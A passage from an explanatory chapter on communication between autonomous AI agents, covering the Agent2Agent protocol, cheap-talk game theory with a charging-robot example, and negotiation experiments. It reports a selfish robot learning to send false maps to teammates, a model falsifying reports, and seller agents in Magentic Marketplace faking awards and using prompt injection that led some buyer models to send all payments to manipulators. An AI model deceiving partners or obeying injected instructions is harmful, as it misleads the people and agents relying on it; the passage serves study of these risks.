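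Dizdarević and colleagues met a similar problem with actions in place of words. To make their human stand-ins stronger, they let the imitators practise with each other for reward. Without a restraint, this produced weak players or players that no longer fitted with people. They therefore added a penalty for departing from the original imitation:

loss = (1 − λ) × task loss + λ × D(imitator, new policy)

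D measures how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from the imitator's, and λ sets the balance between playing well and playing like a person. With this restraint, the stand-ins rarely lost a game outright and still predicted human moves almost as well as before.

Language models that train as a team risk drifting away from human usage. The two summary writers in the section on learning, for example, earned their reward whether or not a reader would have found the summaries clear. Joint training makes drift easy because both agents can change together. Two agents that learned separately from the same reward could also drift if they spoke only to each other. A person in the conversation, or a fixed model of human usage in the training program, keeps the language from drifting because neither changes along with the agents.

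### What a common protocol settles

Developers of separately built systems can agree on a protocol, a fixed set of rules for exchanging messages, instead of relying only on conventions that the agents develop themselves. Google announced one such protocol, Agent2Agent, in April 2025 and in June gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open software.

An agent that uses the protocol publishes a "card", a short file that lists its skills, its network address and how others can prove their identity to it. Suppose a travel agent at one company needs a hotel and finds the card of a booking agent at another:

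1. The travel agent sends a message, which can contain text, files or structured data such as dates.
2. The booking agent opens a task and reports its status, for example that it is working or that it needs more information.
3. If it needs more, the travel agent replies and the task continues.
4. The booking agent marks the task as completed or failed, and returns any result.

The protocol doesn't require either agent to reveal its memory, its tools or how it reached its decisions, so it is consistent with the rule that agents can't read each other's internal states. It also involves no central control, because it sets only the form of an exchange, and each agent decides what to send and whether to accept what it receives. Agents with different hardware, software and training histories can use it as long as their developers follow the same specification.

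A shared protocol leaves much of the meaning open. Both programs recognise the status "completed", but the booking agent may use it once it has reserved a room, while the travel agent treats the room as paid for. A card that offers "hotels near the centre" doesn't specify how near. The developers could define such terms one by one, but Steels's old objection still applies: nobody can agree in advance on a vocabulary for every domain. They could also let the agents write in ordinary language, which covers most cases but is ambiguous.

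The agents can use the status for requesting information to clear up a misunderstanding, but only if one of them suspects it. Gemini and GPT-5.2 each had a safe alternative to guessing and did not use it, because each assumed its own reading was the natural one. A travel agent that made the same assumption would have no reason to ask about payment until the hotel turned its customer away.

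## Talking with partners whose interests differ

The travel agent and the booking agent in the previous section both aimed to get the customer a room. But if the booking agent earns a commission on expensive rooms, it may gain by misleading the travel agent about which rooms are available. The travel agent then has to decide whether to believe the booking agent's messages, even though it understands them.

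Economists call messages cheap talk if they cost nothing to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked when sent. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk from a sender with something to gain can still carry some information if the two sides' interests overlap enough.

### How much a biased speaker can convey

Suppose a delivery robot stops at a charging station that belongs to another company. The robot needs a share t of an hour, and the station's agent knows only that every t from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The robot sends a message, and the station then chooses a charging time y. Other robots are waiting, so the station wants to give exactly what the robot needs, while the robot wants an extra margin b. Each side's loss is the square of its distance from what it wants:

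Station: (y − t)²

Robot: (y − t − b)²

Both sides know b. (If the station had to infer it, the limits on learning with private payoffs would also apply.) The station's best reply to any message is the average need of the robots that would send it.

Let b be 1/20 of an hour, or three minutes. If the station believed every figure, a robot that needed 20 minutes would ask for 23. If the station subtracted three minutes from every request, the robot would ask for 26. No code that reveals the robot's exact need can last, because the robot always gains by shifting its message a little.

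With coarse messages, the robot can no longer exaggerate slightly. Suppose robots say "short" if they need less than 24 minutes and "long" otherwise. The station gives 12 minutes for "short" and 42 for "long", the average need in each group. A robot that needs exactly 24 minutes wants 27, which is halfway between 12 and 42, so it is indifferent between the two messages. A robot that needs 20 minutes wants 23. It would get 11 minutes too few by telling the truth and 19 too many by lying, so it tells the truth.

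The same balance must hold at every cut point when there are more messages. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains what this requires. If two neighbouring intervals had the same length, a robot at the boundary would always choose the higher one, because it wants b more than it needs. To make it indifferent, the higher reply has to rise by 2b. Each reply is the midpoint of its interval, so the higher interval has to be 4b longer than the one below. If the shortest interval has length d, then N intervals fill the hour when

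Nd + 4b(1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)) = Nd + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since d must be positive, N different messages are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

For b = 1/20, the left side is 0.6 with three messages and 1.2 with four, so the robot can use at most three. The shortest interval is then 0.4/3, and the cut points are near 0.13 and 0.47. In minutes:

| Robot needs | Station gives |
|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 4 |
| 8 to 28 | 18 |
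| 28 to 60 | 44 |

The messages get vaguer as the claimed need rises, which deters the robot from exaggerating.

If b is 1/4, or 15 minutes, the left side is exactly 1 for two messages, so the robot can convey nothing. Suppose the station gave no time to robots that claimed to need none and 30 minutes to all others. A robot that needed no time would want 15 minutes, so it would be indifferent between getting 0 and 30, and a robot with even a slight need would prefer 30. No robot with any need would send the lower message, so the station would have to ignore the messages and always give 30 minutes.

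The robot loses from this distrust too. For the three-minute margin, these are the average losses in squared minutes:

| | Station | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 300 | 309 |
| Two messages | 84 | 93 |
| Three messages | 57 | 66 |
| Exact truth, believed | 0 | 9 |

The robot's loss is always 9 higher because the station's replies are correct on average, so exaggerating never gets the robot its three extra minutes overall. The robot would therefore do best if it could commit to telling the truth. But once the station believes it, the robot gains by lying on each single visit.

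Another equilibrium always exists, in which the station ignores every message and the robot sends the same one regardless of its need. Agents that learn by trial and error can get stuck in this equilibrium even when using three different messages would benefit both.

The even spread of needs and the squared losses simplify the arithmetic, but Crawford and Sobel showed under more general assumptions that, in equilibrium, a speaker reports only which interval the truth lies in. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and confirmed the theorem.

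### What joint training does to a conflict

Centralised learning can remove this conflict from an experiment. Suppose the station grants exactly the time requested, and the robot requests t + c, where c is an exaggeration learned in training. If the robot is trained on its own goal, its loss is (c − b)², so training raises c until it equals b, and the robot asks for three minutes too many.

Suppose the training program passes the listener's error back through the message, as in the DIAL method. The station's error is c², where c is the robot's exaggeration, and its slope, 2c, drives c to zero. The robot learns to be honest because the program has trained it to serve the station's goal. If the program instead minimizes the sum of the two losses, c² + (c − b)², the robot learns to exaggerate by b/2, or a minute and a half. This removes part of the conflict, though the robot's owner never agreed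 to that.

A researcher who trained agents this way could wrongly conclude that rivals will learn to trust each other's messages. The researcher can avoid this mistake by calculating each agent's gradient from that agent's own reward. But if the speaker's gradient still passes through the listener's network, the speaker learns which message would move the listener furthest in the speaker's favour. A real competitor wouldn't have that information, so the experiment may exaggerate manipulation instead of hiding it.

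Researchers have a better reason to insist on decentralised learning when agents' interests differ than they do in cooperative games. Passing gradients between agents with a common goal only speeds up their search for a code that both want, but if their goals differ, it can change what one of them is trying to achieve.

### Experiments with selfish agents

For a long time, few researchers studied communication between agents with conflicting interests. In the main experiments that Lazaridou and Baroni surveyed in 2020, the agents shared a reward, and a later survey, *Emergent Language* (2024), found only one work in which agents competed without a common goal.

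#### Dividing peppers and cherries

The best-known early experiment on mixed motives, reported in *Emergent communication through negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), used the negotiation game from the first section. Two agents had to divide up to five each of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent privately valued each kind of item at 0 to 10 points. The agents took turns proposing a division, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing. The limit varied from 4 to 10 turns, because with a known limit the agent moving first could wait and make a lopsided final offer that its partner had to accept.

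In some runs, the agents saw each other's proposals, which were binding. In others, the proposals were hidden, and the agents could exchange only strings of arbitrary symbols, a form of cheap talk. "Selfish" agents got the value of their own items as a reward, and "prosocial" agents got the sum of both agents' rewards. Each agent learned independently, with no gradients passing between them. The results, as a share of the highest possible joint reward, were:

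| | Visible proposals | Cheap talk | No communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish agents | 87% | 75% | 77% |
| Prosocial agents | 93% | 99% | 95% |

Selfish agents bargained sensibly when they could see binding offers. In one game with five peppers, five cherries and a strawberry, agent B's last offer was to keep four peppers and one cherry, which gave agent A 37 points and B 35 out of a possible joint total of 77. When the agents could send only non-binding messages, they mostly repeated a single symbol and took turns getting all the items.

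In a study by Cao and colleagues, when agents were prosocial, the second described what it wanted and the first used this to work out the best division. The researchers trained a classifier to guess the agents' private values from their messages. It was right 81% of the time about the second agent's values but only 26% about the first's. Guesses made without the messages were right 20% of the time. For selfish agents, the classifier's figures were 21% and 25%.

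Cao and colleagues went too far in taking this as evidence that language needs cooperation to emerge. By 2021, agents with separate rewards had learned to communicate under partial competition, using standard learning methods. In one game, the speaker and the listener wanted different points on a circle, and they communicated more when those points were closer together. Selfish agents also learned to talk in a slightly modified version of the negotiation game. Communication emerged only when both agents benefited from it. This fits the charging example, where both sides lose less with three messages than with none.

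The 2018 failure may therefore have depended on the particular game as well as on the agents' selfishness. Cao and colleagues suspected that it was partly due to the lack of repeated meetings, since their agents did not remember earlier games and so could not punish a partner for lying.

#### A manipulator in a cooperative team

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied what one selfish agent can do to a team that trusts its members. In the first task, six simulated robots explored a grid and earned a reward for every cell no robot had visited before. In the second, only cells on one side of a divided grid earned a reward. In the third, sixteen robots had to reach their own goals without blocking each other. Robots within range exchanged messages made of real numbers.

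Blumenkamp and Prorok first trained the whole team to cooperate. They then replaced one robot with a selfish one and trained it to maximize its own reward, without changing the others. Finally, they resumed training the team. The table gives the average return per cooperative robot, followed by the selfish robot's return.

| Task | Original team | Selfish robot silent | Selfish robot sends messages | Team has retrained |
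|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | 67.1 | 58.6, 45.5 | 45.6, 103.7 | 60.8, 32.9 |
| Exploring one side | 52.9 | 47.5, 27.6 | 34.8, 90.9 | 50.8, 10.4 |
| Reaching goals | 29.1 | 28.0, 17.8 | 8.9, 37.7 | 27.1, 5.6 |

Sending messages raised the selfish robot's return by 112% to 229%. To find out what those messages contained, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a decoder on the cooperative robots' messages. The decoder could largely reconstruct what a cooperative robot had seen, but it produced a false map from the selfish robot's messages. The other robots then skipped cells that they wrongly treated as already visited. Nobody had told the selfish robot to deceive the others, and it did so only when the robots competed for rewards. Without that competition, its messages made no difference to the returns.

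The selfish robot had an unusual advantage in training, since its update was

Σ ∇log πⱼ(aⱼ) × Aₙ

Here Aₙ measures how much better things went for the selfish robot than expected, and the sum covers every robot's action. The program adjusted only the selfish robot's weights, but it needed access to the teammates' networks to calculate how each teammate's choices would respond to the selfish robot's messages. An outsider without that access would have to discover the same lies by trial and error, so the figures probably overstate what it could achieve in the same amount of training.

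The team was also easy to deceive because it had met only honest teammates and could not adapt. Robots that had learned independently among honest teammates would have had no more reason to be suspicious. Once the team resumed training, it recovered most of its losses, and the selfish robot did worse than if it had never sent a message. Blumenkamp and Prorok left it to later work to train both sides at once, so the experiment doesn't show whether the selfish robot would have learned new ways to deceive the team.

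Later experiments have tested similar weaknesses in teams of language models. In one, discussed in the third section, a defender falsified its reports, and in another the specialists sent malicious latent messages.

### Language models that buy and sell

A language model that shops for a customer deals with other models that work for sellers. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market from 2025, lets researchers study these dealings before they become common. Assistant agents look for businesses on behalf of customers, discuss terms with the businesses' agents, and pay. No single program chooses for both sides, so the agents meet the autonomy condition while acting.

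In some of the experiments, sellers' agents made up awards or claimed to be more popular than they were. Others used prompt injection, putting instructions into a message in the hope that the receiving model would obey them. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every tactic, but under prompt injection GPT-4o and two small open models sent all their payments to the manipulators. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

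False awards are ordinary cheap talk, and a buyer can discount them if it accounts for every seller's incentive to claim one. Prompt injection differs because it bypasses the buyer's judgement of whether a claim is true. A buyer that obeys an instruction inside a seller's message is not making its own decisions, even though no central process controls it. It behaves like the software objects in the second section, which run whatever method another object calls.

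Buyers also lost out when nobody lied. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better offer. Comparing a few offers would have protected the customers without requiring the buyers to judge who was honest. Training on human text had enabled buyers and sellers to communicate, but it had not made the buyers careful on their customers' behalf.

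### Remedies that leave decisions with the agents

#### Meeting again

In a single visit to the charging station, the robot has no reason to give up a profitable lie. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) analyses the same model when the two sides meet repeatedly and care about the future. It considers only agreements that the two would not both prefer to replace later on, which rules out threats that neither side would want to carry out. On the best such agreements for very patient players, the robot reports its exact need and the station gives it

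y = t + λb, with λ no greater than 1/2

A robot that needs 20 minutes therefore gets at most 21.5 when b is three. At that limit, each side's loss is 2.25 square minutes, compared with 57 and 66 for three messages in a single visit. The compromise favours the station, but the robot also gains a great deal from being believed.

The station can keep the robot honest only if it can detect lies, at least over many visits. If needs are evenly spread, a robot should need more than 40 minutes on about a third of its visits. If it asks for that much on two thirds of them, the station has good reason to stop trusting its requests.

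Reputation extends this to partners who rarely meet, as long as they can recognise each other and pass on what they have learned. Recognition helps agents avoid liars, but it also helps selfish agents find generous partners, as another experiment by Cao and colleagues showed. They trained one agent against a community of ten, some selfish and some prosocial, and then tested it with the prosocial ones. With only one prosocial agent in the community and visible proposals, a selfish agent that moved first got 81% of its maximum possible reward. When the agents had name tags, it got 96%, because it had learned which partner would give way.

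A bad reputation also does little harm to an agent that can return under a new name. Software agents are easy to copy and rename, so a newcomer may have to accept worse terms until it builds a record.

#### Proof

Theorists also study messages that a sender can withhold but cannot fake. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats these as the main alternative to cheap talk and traces the approach to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. Suppose the robot can show the station its battery reading but cannot alter it. The station announces that it will give no time to a robot that doesn't show its reading. A robot that needs 20 minutes and wants 23 then prefers to prove its need and get 20. The same is true for every other need, so the station always learns how much time the robot needs. This works even when the robot wants 15 extra minutes, in which case cheap talk would convey nothing.

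Proof is the best of these remedies when available, since it works on the first visit and doesn't depend on the partner's motives. But it requires evidence that the sender can't control, which is hard to get. A digital signature proves that a reading came from the robot, but the robot's owner may have tampered with the sensor. A travel agent can check that a hotel exists and has confirmed the booking, but can't easily check that the room is quiet.

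#### Making lies expensive

Messages become more believable if misleading someone has a cost. *Truth and Deception* (2026) considers a sender who wants the receiver's estimate P to be high but loses something if it differs from what the sender itself expects, E:

P − (e/2)(P − E)²

This is largest at P = E + 1/e, so the sender wants an estimate 1/e above its own and acts like the robot with a margin of 1/e. Doubling the cost of deception therefore halves the margin. At the charging station, reducing b from 15 minutes to 7.5 allows two messages instead of none, and reducing it from three minutes to 1.5 allows four instead of three.

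Lost business, a contractual penalty or the agent's own training might deter it from deceiving a partner. Someone, usually a court, has to enforce a penalty. A trained reluctance to deceive needs no outside enforcer, but a partner from another company can't inspect the training and has to rely on the developer's description of it.

An agent can also pay to make its messages more credible. Austen-Smith and Banks added such payments to Crawford and Sobel's model in 2000. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, which builds on their work, distinguishes signals that cost a liar more than an honest sender from "burned money", which costs every sender the same and benefits nobody. A money-back guarantee is a signal of the first kind, because it is expensive for a hotel that disappoints its guests and cheap for one that does not.

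Burned money can still reveal a robot's need, because robots with a greater need gain more from a long charge. With the same 15-minute margin, suppose the station gives 45 minutes to a robot that pays a fee and 15 to one that does not. The fee is 900 squared minutes, the unit used for losses. A robot that needs 40 minutes wants 55, so getting 45 instead of 15 cuts its loss from 1,600 to 100, and it pays. A robot that needs 20 wants 35, so the longer charge cuts its loss by only 300, and it does not pay. Robots that need more than 30 minutes pay and those that need less do not, which makes the station's replies correct on average.

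The station's average loss falls from 300 to 75, but the robot's rises from 525 to 750 once the fee is included. The robot therefore loses less by being distrusted than by proving itself this way. A costly signal can solve the listener's problem and still leave the speaker worse off, so it is a poor choice when evidence or repeated dealing would work.

### Remedies with a central party

A mediator can pass messages between two agents without bringing back central control, because both agents still make their own decisions. It can help them even without checking any facts. In the charging model, it can help by sometimes passing on the wrong message.

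Suppose the robot again wants 15 extra minutes. It tells the mediator whether it needs more or less than 15 minutes. The mediator always passes on "less" correctly, but it turns "more" into "less" one time in three. When the station hears "more", the need must lie between 15 and 60 minutes, so the station gives the average, 37.5. When it hears "less", the robot is equally likely to need less or more than 15 minutes, so the station gives the average need, 22.5.

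A robot that needs 15 minutes wants 30, halfway between the two replies. Robots that need less prefer 22.5 and those that need more prefer 37.5, so all of them tell the mediator the truth. The errors make "less" a more attractive message, because the station can no longer treat it as a sign of very little need. Direct cheap talk could convey nothing here, but with the mediator the station's average loss falls from 300 to 244 and the robot's from 525 to 469.

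The agents don't strictly need a mediator, since a faulty channel that replaced one message in three with "less" would have the same effect. But the errors must be outside both agents' control. The benefit would disappear if the robot could resend its message until it got through, or if the station could find out which messages were wrong.

Platforms usually offer services beyond passing on messages, such as confirming who owns an agent, keeping a record of complaints, and holding a customer's money until the hotel honours the booking. Each of these services strengthens a remedy that agents could in principle use on their own. A shared record lets agents check the reputation of strangers, and held payments make a false promise expensive. The agents still decide what to say, believe and buy, so they remain autonomous.

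The platform could go further by reading every robot's battery level and assigning the charging times itself. That would end the lying, but it would also be central control, leaving the robots nothing to negotiate. This may be worthwhile for two companies that share one depot, but competitors would have to give the platform access to their machines and accept how it ranks their needs.

Using a platform also means trusting its owner. If a charging platform takes a share of every fee, it gains from longer charges, as the robots do. The station then has the same reason to doubt the platform's reports as the robots', unless it can check the battery readings behind them. A platform is easier to trust if both sides run it jointly or can inspect its records, though someone has to pay for the inspections.
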